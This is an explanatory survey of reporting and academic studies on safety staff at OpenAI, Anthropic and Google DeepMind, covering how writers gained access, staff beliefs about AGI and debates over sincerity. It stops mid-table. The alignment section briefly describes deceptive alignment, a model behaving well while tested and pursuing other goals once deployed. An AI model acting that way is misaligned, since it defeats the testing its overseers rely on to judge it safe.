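# Reporting and ethnography on safety work inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

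## The companies, their safety teams and how writers got inside

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train many of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in the field call such companies frontier labs. Each employs staff whose job is to keep its models from doing harm. Since 2019 journalists and book authors have tried to describe these workplaces from the inside, particularly what the safety staff do and how much weight their objections carry. Academic fieldwork on the same people forms a separate literature. The labs guard their buildings and documents closely, so what each writer learned depends a good deal on how they got access.

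### The three labs

OpenAI started in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Its articles of incorporation legally required it to benefit humanity. Musk left in 2018. Altman became chief executive and set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit, and Microsoft invested about $13 billion in it. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made OpenAI famous, came out in November 2022. A year later the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Most employees threatened to leave with him, and he was reinstated in less than five days. Staff now call this "the Blip". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who retold the episode in The New Yorker in April 2026, treat it as central to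 understanding the company. Much of what outsiders know about safety work at OpenAI came out of the dispute behind the dismissal.

Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety team, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and together they founded Anthropic, also in San Francisco. Its models are called Claude and sell best to businesses. The founders started it as a research institute, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that none of them wanted to start a company. In *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article of February 2026, Lewis-Kraus is willing to believe this, though he thinks it looks a little silly given the company's $350 billion valuation.

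Google DeepMind is the oldest of the three and the only one that belongs to a larger company. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy with a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI research group in 2023. Hassabis now leads AI research for Google and has won a Nobel prize, but at the start almost nobody would fund DeepMind. It had no product or business plan and was running out of money when Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund backed it because he personally believed human-level AI was possible. Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer, told this story in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She had been reading *The Infinity Machine*, the biography of Hassabis by Mallaby (2026).

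### AGI, alignment and safety teams

The three labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It is called "general" to distinguish it from programs with a single skill, such as playing chess. Superintelligence would go further and far exceed human minds. There is no agreed test for either, and the companies define AGI differently.

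Writers covering the labs also define AGI differently. In WNYC Studios' radio programme *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz described AGI as a system that could do any cognitive task a person can do, arguably better, and said that the technology was not quite there. About six months later, in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI had already met his own definition, which requires only a system as intelligent, honest and reliable as a random stranger off the street. Models improved in the months between, but the two disagree mostly because Marantz's definition is more demanding, since no random stranger can do everything that some person somewhere can do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel warns in a footnote to *The Scaling Era*, his oral history of the field, that every interviewee uses a different definition. Arena Magazine's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle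 of Intelligence* singles out the footnote as one of the most revealing sentences in the book. When a lab employee tells a reporter that AGI is two years off, the strength of the claim depends on what that employee would count as AGI.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system can follow an instruction to the letter and still do something terrible. Farrow and Marantz give the stock example of a machine that is told to clean up the environment and gets rid of the greatest polluter, the human race. A subtler worry is called deceptive alignment. A model might behave well while its developers test it and pursue other goals once in use. If that can happen, good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, and much of alignment research is an attempt to get around this problem.

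A safety team here means a group of staff assigned to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's models. OpenAI announced its best-known safety team, "superalignment", in 2023 under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and dissolved it the following year. At Anthropic, Lewis-Kraus spent time with people who work on interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a model. Other safety staff test models before release and contribute to the system card, the report on capabilities and risks that a lab publishes with a model. All of them need compute, the processing power used to train and run models, and they compete for it with colleagues who build products.

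Safety staff are hard to separate clearly from other staff. Sun told 80,000 Hours that most people who work on making models more capable also care whether those models are aligned, partly because an unaligned model is hard to sell. A writer who counts safety staff by job title will get a smaller number than one who counts everyone whose work makes a model better behaved.

Many safety staff and funders came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning. Open Philanthropy, a foundation at the centre of the movement, gave OpenAI thirty million dollars when OpenAI was a nonprofit. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, his adviser Chris Lehane described the dismissal as a coup by rogue effective altruists. Later accounts of the labs therefore use the label both as a description and as an accusation.

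### The main accounts

Much of the inside reporting on the three labs comes from six long accounts published in 2025 and 2026. Two are books about OpenAI that both came out on 20 May 2025. *Empire of AI*, by Hao, a former reporter for The Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review, is a critical history of the company. *The Optimist*, by Hagey (2025), a Wall Street Journal reporter, is a biography of Altman. Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, published his biography of Hassabis in March 2026. *The AGI Chronicles*, by Roose, came out on 6 October 2026 and covers all three companies. Roose, until recently a technology columnist at The New York Times, said he wanted to leave a neutral record. The other two accounts are New Yorker articles, one by Lewis-Kraus on Anthropic and one of about 16,000 words by Farrow and Marantz on Altman.

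| Account | Date | Lab | Kind of access | Interviews, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | May 2025 | OpenAI | Early visit to the company; book written without its cooperation; e-mails and Slack messages | About 300, with some 260 people |
| Hagey, *The Optimist* | May 2025 | OpenAI | Altman's cooperation | More than 200 |
| Lewis-Kraus, *What Is Claude?* | February 2026 | Anthropic | Hosted visits | No figure stated |
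| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | March 2026 | Google DeepMind | Long conversations with Hassabis; rivals and critics | More than 30 hours with Hassabis; no total stated |
| Farrow and Marantz, The New Yorker | April 2026 | OpenAI | Leaked memos and notes; conversations with Altman | More than 100 people; Altman more than a dozen times |
| Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* | October 2026 | All three | Interviews with insiders; unpublished company documents and research memos | More than 150 |

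The figures in the last column are hard to compare. Hao counts interviews and people separately, and only about half of the interviews, 150 with 90 people, were with current or former OpenAI employees. Big Think describes the 260 more loosely, as people employed by the company or close to it. Hagey's publisher cites more than 200 interviews, while a bookseller's description of her book gives more than 250, plus several hours with Altman. Roose's 150 are spread across three companies. None of these totals separates out the interviewees who worked on safety.

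Three of the six accounts are about OpenAI alone, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind have one each. General statements about "the labs" therefore tend to rest on OpenAI, whose leaders fought in public and whose former staff have had the most reason to talk. Google DeepMind looks calmer in print, perhaps only because fewer people have written about it.

### How the writers got in

Reporters have long used the term "hosted visit" for a visit in which a company invites them onto its premises and decides where they can go, usually with press staff present. Lewis-Kraus describes a strict version at Anthropic's headquarters, which he first visited in May 2025. The building has no sign outside, and the company keeps all but two of its ten floors closed to outsiders. Guards intervened at once if he crossed the wrong threshold. Even in the tenth-floor café, which was open to him, a chaperone accompanied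 him to the bathroom.

Within those limits, Lewis-Kraus saw a fair amount. Anthropic had put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop, a lunchroom fridge with an iPad on it, and told it to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the fridge. Project Vend was meant to test whether the model could run a business over weeks, though Lewis-Kraus thought the staff also just wanted to know what Claude was "like". He found Japanese cider and a bag of rotting potatoes in the fridge. Joshua Batson, a mathematician on the interpretability team, told him on the record that he says "please" and "thank you" to Claude at home but bothers less at work. A reporter working by phone would have missed most of these details, which convey how the staff feel about the model they are testing.

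Lewis-Kraus heard other parts of the same story second-hand. The shop's worst day was in April, before his first visit, when a fire sale of tungsten cubes cut its net worth by 17 per cent. He writes that he was told the cubes ended up on nearly every desk on the closed floors. That detail matters little, but any arguments the safety staff have about whether a model is fit to release also happen on those floors, where a visitor on these terms cannot watch them. The employees he meets are in good standing, talk at their employer's invitation and have good reason to be tactful.

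Farrow and Marantz also toured OpenAI's offices, where they noticed plaques and merchandise with the words "Feel the AGI". Their article adds that the phrase was originally Sutskever's and that he had used it to caution colleagues about the risks, so its meaning had changed after the Blip. From the tour alone, it would have seemed like a cheerful company slogan. Writers can notice such details on a hosted visit, but they are unlikely to learn there what the details mean.

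Mallaby's access came through Hassabis, who talked with him for more than thirty hours. That is far more time than a chief executive normally gives anyone, and long enough for a subject to run out of prepared answers. David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, interviewed Altman once, in 2023, and said on the WNYC programme that it had been like interviewing a cloud. Hassabis was more forthcoming with Mallaby. He lambasted the leaders of Silicon Valley companies he deals with and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, explained in almost religious terms why he builds AI.

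But the leader also has the most to gain from the portrait. Mallaby concludes that Hassabis wants scientific enlightenment, not money or power. That may be true, but Hassabis would presumably like readers to think so, and no amount of conversation with him could settle it. Mallaby seems to have been aware of this, and also spoke to Mustafa Suleyman, Hassabis's estranged co-founder; Sutskever, a rival; and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who fears for human survival. All three, though, are prominent people with positions of their own in the field. Thirty hours with the chief executive give little idea of how different Google DeepMind looks to a safety researcher three levels down.

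Time with a leader may also soften a hostile writer. After more than a dozen conversations with Altman, Farrow said on the same programme that he leaned away from the most sinister interpretations of him and thought Altman was now reckoning with his habit of pleasing people. Farrow may be right, since he has seen more of Altman than most readers who criticise Altman have. But he formed this judgement after long personal contact, much as Mallaby did.

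Hao, by contrast, wrote her book without OpenAI's cooperation. She had visited the company in 2019 for MIT Technology Review and was, according to Democracy Now!, the first journalist to profile it. OpenAI declined to take part in the book, and Altman criticised it on social media. But Hao had kept up her sources inside the company, and she spoke to about ninety current and former employees and obtained e-mails and Slack messages. Many people in such reporting speak on background, which means the writer may publish what they say but not identify them.

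An author who owes the company nothing can also decide for herself who counts as part of it. Hao went to Kenya, where low-paid contractors had sorted graphic material by severity for use in training ChatGPT. This is safety work in the ordinary sense, since it helps a model learn what not to produce, but the contractors belonged to no safety team, and a visitor touring the San Francisco office would not have heard about them. Hao lost access, however, to the leadership's own explanation of its decisions at the time she was writing. She had to reconstruct it from documents and from people who had been present, and those who talk against their employer's wishes are unlikely to be representative of its staff.

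Hagey's book allows a rough comparison with Hao's, because Hagey wrote about Altman in the same months with his help. Tim Wu, who reviewed both books for The New York Times, found that they drew largely on the same sources and judged Hao's broader, darker and more critical. So access alone does not explain the difference in tone; Hagey and Hao also set out to write different books. Altman's cooperation did not make Hagey's portrait flattering either. Farrow and Marantz cite her book for the report that senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first company, twice asked its board to remove him, though a board member denied that the attempts were serious.

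Farrow and Marantz's own article relies mainly on private documents. In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever and like-minded colleagues compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents about Altman and Brockman, with explanatory text. Some of the images were phone photographs of a screen, apparently taken that way so that nothing would show on company devices. Sutskever sent the finished memos to fellow board members as disappearing messages. The reporters also obtained more than two hundred pages related to Dario Amodei, including private notes he had kept for years under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI". His colleagues had been passing these around Silicon Valley.

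In 2023 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo. According to Sutskever's memos, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the model did not need safety approval, citing the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. Murati asked Kwon over Slack, and he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. The message recorded Kwon's reaction more exactly than an interview two years later could have. OpenAI told the reporters that the matter was "not a big deal" and did not claim that the message was false.

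The documents vary in quality, however. Kwon's message records his own words at the time, but Altman's earlier remarks to Murati come from someone's report of a conversation. Amodei's notes are also mostly reports of conversations. In one he recalls Brockman saying that he wanted "money and power", which Brockman disputes. The reporters print such denials beside the claims, along with Altman's many statements that he does not remember, and these responses are worth reading.

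Who made the collections also matters. Sutskever compiled his to persuade a board, and he probably left out occasions when Altman behaved well. Murati, who supplied some of his material, has since left OpenAI, as has Sutskever. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that Sutskever and Amodei went on to found their own AI companies. Murati did too, and all three now compete with Altman. But Sutskever and Murati were still at OpenAI when the memos were compiled, and Amodei began his notes while he worked there, so commercial rivalry cannot explain why they started keeping records, though it could explain why the documents later circulated. The New Yorker also discloses an interest: its owner, Condé Nast, has an agreement that lets OpenAI display its content in search results.

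The reporters say that neither collection contains a single conclusive piece of evidence. They found a long series of smaller alleged deceptions, and their sources disagreed about whether these add up to something grave. Leaks can also reveal only what someone wrote down and kept. Roose told CBS News that he began his book because the important conversations were taking place in Slack threads and disappearing Signal messages, and he felt the story slipping away. Sutskever's memos would also have disappeared if nobody had saved a copy. Routine safety work that nobody thought worth photographing leaves much less evidence.

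Sun, finally, lives in San Francisco and goes to the same parties as the people who build AI, but does not try to get into their offices. She calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". For one project she had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers from the frontier labs, some of them friends and some strangers, about their broad views on AI. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with middling grades, nearly all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea.

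A press officer probably wouldn't have approved that answer. Roose similarly noticed that people often give a much higher estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity in private than in public, because they don't want to look crazy. Writers who know people socially also hear what they are doing with their lives. A friend in a doctoral programme at Berkeley told Sun that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and take jobs at AI labs.

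But that figure is one friend's impression of one cohort, and the rest of Sun's evidence has the same weakness. She gave 80,000 Hours no count of her interviews, and nobody else can check them because they were off the record. She chose people partly through acquaintance. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, questioned how seriously to take talk at parties, suggesting that some of the bleaker remarks might be posturing or edgy humour. Sun agreed that there was hyperbole, but said that jokes let people say what they otherwise could not, and that she had seen friends change jobs over the fears behind them. This is a reasonable defence of listening to the jokes, but conversations about the future of the world reveal little about a safety researcher's daily work.

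Sun calls these conversations "almost" ethnographies, and the qualifier is fair. In participant observation, ethnographers live or work among a group for months and record what people do as well as what they say. They normally also publish an account of their method. None of the accounts described here is an independent, long-term ethnography from inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Probably nobody has published one, although a thesis or little-read article could have escaped notice. The labs' secrecy would be enough to explain the absence, since a researcher who may not leave the café unaccompanied cannot follow a team through the months before a release. Until someone publishes such a study, outsiders will know about the meetings where safety staff win or lose arguments only from attendees' memories and any papers they kept.

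## What lab staff believe about AGI and why they build it

Lab staff talk more readily about their beliefs than about release meetings, and writers have recorded much of what they say. Many expect AGI within years, think there is some chance that it will kill everyone, and are building it anyway. Writers who have spent time with them mostly conclude that they are sincere, though outsiders often suspect otherwise. These writers disagree about how much that sincerity matters.

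### Scenes of belief

The most retold scene, from Hao's *Empire of AI*, is of Sutskever telling a group of OpenAI scientists in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." According to people who were there, he assured them that going into it would be optional. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, report that he wanted the bunker because he expected governments around the world to want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection. A researcher who heard him told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". OpenAI and Sutskever did not reply to Fortune's request for comment, which was made outside normal hours.

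It was a colleague of Sutskever's who used the word "rapture". Sutskever's own reason for the bunker is closer to an ordinary security worry, though a bunker is an odd response to it, and the line about its being optional may have been a joke. Retellings have made the scene stranger. Futurism's *Hunker Down* calls him a mad scientist, but it and Fortune's article both drew on Hao's reporting in The Atlantic and had no new witness.

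Hao also describes Sutskever burning an effigy that represented a deceitful AGI, which fits the worry about deceptive alignment. He performed the ritual for colleagues, so it was probably not marketing.

It is less clear what these people meant by AGI. OpenAI officially defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work". But in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalls a joke from the company's early days that every employee would give a different definition. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that staff voted each year on when AGI would arrive, mostly as a fun way to bond. Their estimates differed widely, and half the lab bet that it would arrive within 15 years. Some of that spread must come from staff voting on different things. A joke and an office poll are weak evidence, but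 they suggest that staff could share a goal without agreeing on what would count as reaching it.

Fear was easier to find at Anthropic. Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, describes several weeks at the company before it released Claude 2. Anthropic, which then had 160 employees, invited him after he had written about an alarming exchange with another company's chatbot. He interviewed executives and researchers and sat in on product meetings. Dread was a dominant theme, though he had thought he might be shown a sunny picture of helpful chatbots. One worker said he routinely had trouble falling asleep because of AI. Another put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within the decade at 20 per cent. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

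These striking remarks come from a few people. Roose also met Ben Mann, a co-founder who said he was "actually not too concerned". Mann seemed out of place at first, but after spending more time at the company, Roose decided that many of the staff held similar views. They worried obsessively about what would happen if nobody solved alignment in time, but they thought somebody could solve it. The worker who could not sleep was probably among the most worried.

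Later estimates are somewhat lower than the one Roose heard over lunch. In 2026 he told CBS News that, if pressed, he would put the chance of extinction at about 10 per cent. He said this was roughly the median among the AI researchers he knows and made him an optimist in San Francisco. Sun says that about 10 per cent is not uncommon at the labs. Neither conducted a survey, and none of the people giving these estimates shows how they reached them. The figures are probably more useful as a measure of how worried people are than as forecasts.

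### Reasons for taking the job

Sun told 80,000 Hours that if she thought her work had a high chance of displacing millions of jobs and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, she probably wouldn't do it. So she asked researchers at the labs why they did. The most common answer was the hope that, if AGI goes well, it will cure all disease and make goods so cheap that people can live on a basic income and spend their time on family and community. She thinks this vision genuinely inspires them, and that they accept the risks and the near-term disruption for its sake.

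Many people in the industry also think somebody will build AGI whatever they do. Sun found this determinism more disturbing than the hope. She sketched the thoughts of an imaginary Anthropic employee who worries about the consequences of the work but expects OpenAI, xAI and Google to carry on if Anthropic stops. Such a person might decide to stay and make the product safer, and think they might as well get rich too. The employee is Sun's composite, but the sketch shows how easily these motives can combine in one person.

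People in San Francisco talk, half joking, about a "permanent underclass" of everyone who owns no share of AI when machines can do most paid work. On this view, equity in a lab is the only economic leverage that will last, and people who lack it have condemned their children to the underclass too. Sun says that most people don't literally believe this, but she has talked to many young workers who tried for a job at a lab because of it. A friend at Berkeley told her that doctoral students were shaping their dissertations to suit the labs' hiring. High salaries would attract people anyway, but the fear of being left without a stake only makes sense to someone who expects AGI to work, so a person who joins a lab for this reason is also showing belief in AGI.

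Sun met a smaller group whose views she calls "successionist-lite". At a conference workshop, one man told her he worried less about what would happen to humans than about a future in which "the monkeys", meaning humans, were still in charge. Another influential figure said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun withheld their names because the conversations were off the record. She describes them as prominent in the AI community but does not say they work at a lab. She doubts the view is common among lab staff.

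Her list leaves out curiosity, a motive that appears in Mallaby's book. Hinton, who worked on AI at Google for years, once said that he expected political systems to use the technology to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton replied that he could offer the usual arguments, "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Few people in these accounts are as frank about their motives. His answer is a reason to be careful with more elaborate justifications, since someone who loves the work will find arguments for continuing it.

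### The argument for building what one fears

Anthropic's founders acted on an elaborate justification for building AGI. It starts from the premise that AGI is possible, perhaps soon, and that no single group can prevent it. Several of the founders had a technical reason for believing this. At OpenAI they had studied scaling laws, which predict how capable a model will be from the amount of data and processing power used to train it. They saw that a lab could make a model smarter mainly by adding more of both, without major changes to its design. Anyone who can pay for the processors can do this, and a scientist who refuses to do it doesn't stop anyone else.

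Amodei argued to Roose that if AGI is coming regardless, it matters who gets there first. In his thought experiment, everyone of good conscience refuses to build AI, and the only builders left are people who don't care. Roose was not fully persuaded. The argument reminded him of the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with one, and it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure when safety starts to hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's founders were well aware that competition could corrupt a lab's motives, because they thought this had happened at OpenAI.

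Amodei's other reason was that safety researchers need to study powerful models, because weak ones don't have the same abilities or faults. He also argued that the danger and its solution are "coupled with each other", and gave Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI, as an example. Researchers write a list of principles for a model to follow, and a second model checks its answers against the list and corrects them. This works only if the models understand language well enough to recognise a breach, so the ability that makes a model more dangerous also makes it easier to restrain.

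This part of the argument is a fairly convincing reason to study the best models, but a weaker reason to found a company. The founders at first considered doing safety research on other companies' models, but became convinced that they needed their own. Whether they were right depends on how much access a rival would have given them and how honest they could have been about their findings.

Once they had decided to build, they needed hundreds of millions of dollars for processors, and a company that raises that much has to sell something. Amodei told Roose that profit was not the main reason to compete. He said that if Anthropic never released anything, it might solve every safety problem while the public kept using other companies' unsafe models. Mann hoped that customers would compare models on safety, so that labs would compete to be the safest. By 2023, though, a leaked fundraising document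 suggested that Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion for a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Even someone who accepts all the earlier reasoning could reasonably question whether Anthropic was still following the same plan.

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, rejected the conclusion, telling Roose that a developer who truly believes language models carry existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Liang and Amodei disagree mainly about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. If rivals would reach the same point at the same time anyway, stopping would achieve little and remove a careful competitor. But if each additional lab speeds up the others, stopping would delay AGI, and the labs are themselves part of the reason it seems to be coming anyway.

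Some evidence suggests that labs speed each other up. Hao told Big Think that Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they were unhappy that Google dominated AI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they thought it had become too commercial. In both cases, people who distrusted the leading lab founded another. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it because employees feared misuse. According to Mallaby, OpenAI still hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product.

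Mallaby nevertheless leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. He may be right, since someone else could have found the scaling laws and Google already had the money. But nobody can test what would have happened without OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the people who say the race would have happened anyway took part in it.

### Szilard and the secluded laboratory

Roose told CBS News that Amodei's scientific hero is the physicist Leo Szilard and that Amodei's attitude to AI comes directly from the Manhattan Project. Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, tried to keep it secret, and when that failed urged the American government to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany could. Amodei has said that he identifies with Szilard, as The Information reports, and Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, in which Szilard is a central character, has become essential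 reading at Anthropic.

The comparison explains why someone might help build a technology he already feared, since Szilard's fear was the reason he helped. Anthropic's unreleased 2022 version of Claude looks a little like Szilard's attempt at secrecy. But Szilard feared one enemy in a war and had no product to sell, while Anthropic competes for customers with other American companies whose leaders also think they are the good guys. His story is also less encouraging than it first seems, because Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. In 1945 Szilard circulated a petition urging restraint in using the American bomb against Japan, but he had almost no say in how the project he had helped to start would end.

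In Mallaby's account, Hassabis has different heroes. As a scientist, he wants to understand reality better than Newton or Einstein did. He also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel who trains on a remote space station to command humanity's side in a war with another species. For years Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on building a safe superintelligence. Mallaby sees the imagined centre as a mixture of Ender's station and the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico.

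Hassabis and Amodei both wanted careful people to build AGI first. Hassabis hoped a single team could do it without a race, and he drew up plans for overseeing that team. Amodei accepted that a race was already under way. OpenAI's founding in 2015 had already spoiled Hassabis's plan, since the best researchers now had somewhere else to go. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Hassabis was telling Mallaby, "This is wartime." By then he was in much the same position as Amodei, running a lab in a race.

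### Sincerity, ideology and salesmanship

Roose told CBS News that Amodei's argument is "genuine and sincere", that Amodei has held the position for a long time, and that it is not a backhanded marketing stunt. He declined to say whether the argument is correct, so a reader can accept his account of what Amodei thinks and still believe that Anthropic should close. Roose is not a hostile observer, however, and by the end of his weeks at Anthropic in 2023 he had come to find the company's anxiety reassuring.

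Hao accepts much of this but draws a darker conclusion. She first thought the talk of utopia and doom was rhetoric that helped companies gather power. Then she met people whose voices trembled as they described AI going rogue in a couple of years and killing everyone they loved. She now thinks many staff believe what they say, and she divides them into "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect destruction. The two groups argue fiercely about how fast to build and release AI, but in her account both conclude that they should control the technology themselves and not share it with the public.

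Hao focuses on what the belief allows. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she argued that Altman gave OpenAI a mission because it was starting late, could not match Google's capital and needed another way to attract talent and goodwill. She pointed to a 2013 blog post, written two years before OpenAI existed, in which Altman quoted a remark that the most successful people build religions and added that "the best way to build a religion is actually to build a company". She told Big Think that this sense of purpose narrows employees' view and convinces them that the ends justify the means, much as a civilising mission did for people who served old empires. Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, sums up the idea as a belief system that justifies expansion even when the expansion defies the stated mission.

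The blog post shows that Altman understood how useful a higher purpose is, but not that he disbelieved in the one he later chose. Many sincere founders have also noticed that sincerity helps them recruit. Hao's better evidence comes from the three days she spent at the company in 2019. She found a lab that professed openness and collaboration but was secretive and competitive. It also professed to have no commercial intent, though it had just taken a billion dollars from Microsoft.

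The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more sceptical still. In *The AI Con* (2025) they argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term that leads people to imagine understanding and agency in software that has neither. They regard predictions of doom and promises of abundance as versions of the same sales pitch, because both present AI as a single autonomous force. In their view, a company that warns about its product's terrible power is also advertising that power. They add that while the public argues about a speculative future, it pays less attention to the workers and stolen creative work behind existing systems, and to the energy those systems use.

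Several writers have described how talk of AGI and safety could help the labs commercially. Merchant, in a report for the AI Now Institute, writes that before DALL-E and ChatGPT, OpenAI had no business model and pointed investors and the public to its pursuit of AGI instead. Hao told Democracy Now! that when senators asked Altman about jobs and copyright, he turned their attention to rogue systems that did not exist yet. Roose noted in 2023 that Anthropic's reputation for safety had improved its image and its executives' standing with lawmakers. But Merchant also says that OpenAI's leaders believed AGI would bring in the profits, so they may have believed in what they were selling.

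These explanations are more compatible than their proponents make them sound. A researcher can be truly afraid of AI while the company uses that fear to raise money, and both the fear and its use can help the company grow. The proponents mainly disagree about whether researchers would still be afraid without the rewards, and whether their fear ever stops a lab from doing something profitable.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

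The accounts suggest that lab staff talk of doom more when no customer or investor is listening, which would be hard to explain if they did it to sell chatbots. Sutskever talked about his bunker to colleagues. Roose heard higher estimates of the chance of doom in private, and these are also hard to explain as advertising. Hao, who would have had good reason to report cynicism among staff, reports that many of them are frightened.

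People still perform to some degree when they talk to a journalist, even off the record, so documents written at the time, such as the research memos behind Roose's book, would be better evidence. But even private statements help little in Altman's case. Boomers and doomers at OpenAI each told Hao that he was one of them, so he may be telling each group what it wants to hear.

Beliefs are harder to fake when acting on them costs money. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld a language model called GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it, and many outside experts dismissed this as a publicity stunt. Hao eventually concluded that doomers inside the company had led the decision because they wanted time to make the model safer. The boomers, who had never wanted to withhold it, resented being criticized for the decision. This counts against the idea that the decision was only a stunt, although a sincere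 decision can also bring good publicity.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 looks like an even bigger sacrifice now, since OpenAI went on to win the public's attention with ChatGPT. Sun adds that Anthropic declines to sell to Chinese companies despite the commercial incentive, because of Amodei's beliefs about authoritarian governments. Both choices count against the view that mission never restrains growth. But Anthropic did release Claude once ChatGPT had created a market, and Hao could fairly say that the company held back only until it stood to lose too much by waiting. This makes her thesis difficult to test, because a lab that expands confirms it and one that holds back may only be waiting. Only a lab that gave up a large and lasting advantage would count clearly against it.

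Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. He told Clearer Thinking that he tries not to guess at lab leaders' motives, but that many of them wrote about these matters long before they were billionaires. Someone who only wanted to get rich would have chosen a more respectable subject, since at the time, by Hao's account, scientists looked down on the term AGI and DeepMind's founders struggled to find funding.

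Amodei's early life is the best documented. His father died of a rare illness in 2006, and Amodei moved from theoretical physics to biology. Within four years, a breakthrough had changed the illness from 50 per cent fatal to 95 per cent curable. He told Big Technology in 2025 that biology had seemed too complex for human researchers alone, and that AI looked like the only technology that could help. A former girlfriend confirmed how much the death had shaped him. He joined an AI team at the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014, well before Anthropic existed. He now tells the story partly to rebut people who call him a doomer, a label that makes him angry. The story is good evidence that he wanted AI's benefits early on. It is much weaker evidence of when he began to fear AI, and his critics call that fear marketing.

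Most lab employees joined later, when belief in AGI already paid well, so this test hardly works for them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Roose that many colleagues were sceptical of long-term dangers when they joined and grew concerned when they saw how fast the models improved. Hao has followed people at OpenAI whose beliefs also changed dramatically after they joined, and she attributes this to an echo chamber in which everyone they respect says the same things. Scholars would call such a group an epistemic community, one that shares its own standards for what counts as knowledge. Kaplan and Hao describe much the same change, and we can't tell from interviews whether the models or the colleagues caused it. OpenAI's yearly votes on AGI might show the cause if someone could compare many years of results with what the models could do and what employees' shares were worth each year,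 but Hao's 2020 profile gives the result for only one year.

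## What academic studies of AI safety workers have found

Social scientists have had even less access to the frontier labs than journalists. Most of their published work on AI safety staff relies on interviews, surveys, job advertisements and public online material. But academics normally explain whom they asked, how they found them and what they wanted to know, which reporters seldom do in detail. Readers can therefore check how many participants worked at a frontier lab, though the number is usually very small or unknown.

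### Who took part

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, an information scientist, and four colleagues from Princeton published a paper on how the AI safety community sustains itself and produces knowledge. McLean (2024) reported on interviews with safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, with funding from FAR AI, a nonprofit that does safety research. The sociologist Gil Eyal and his collaborator Anna Thieser have studied what organisations look for when they hire safety staff. Stanford PACS announced a talk on their early results in its *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper on the American Sociological Association's programme for August 2026, is almost certainly theirs, since its title is nearly the same as the talk's.

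Two larger interview studies came out in 2026. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues asked people who work on AI safety and ethics how much they value research with human participants.

The closest thing to an ethnography is a doctoral project by Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale (not the Kaplan who is Anthropic's chief scientist). In *Encoding the Future*, Kaplan (2024) planned to follow AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area at industry sites and outside work.

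| Study | Question | Material | Frontier-lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | How does the AI safety community sustain itself? | Career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers, prize competitions | No head count |
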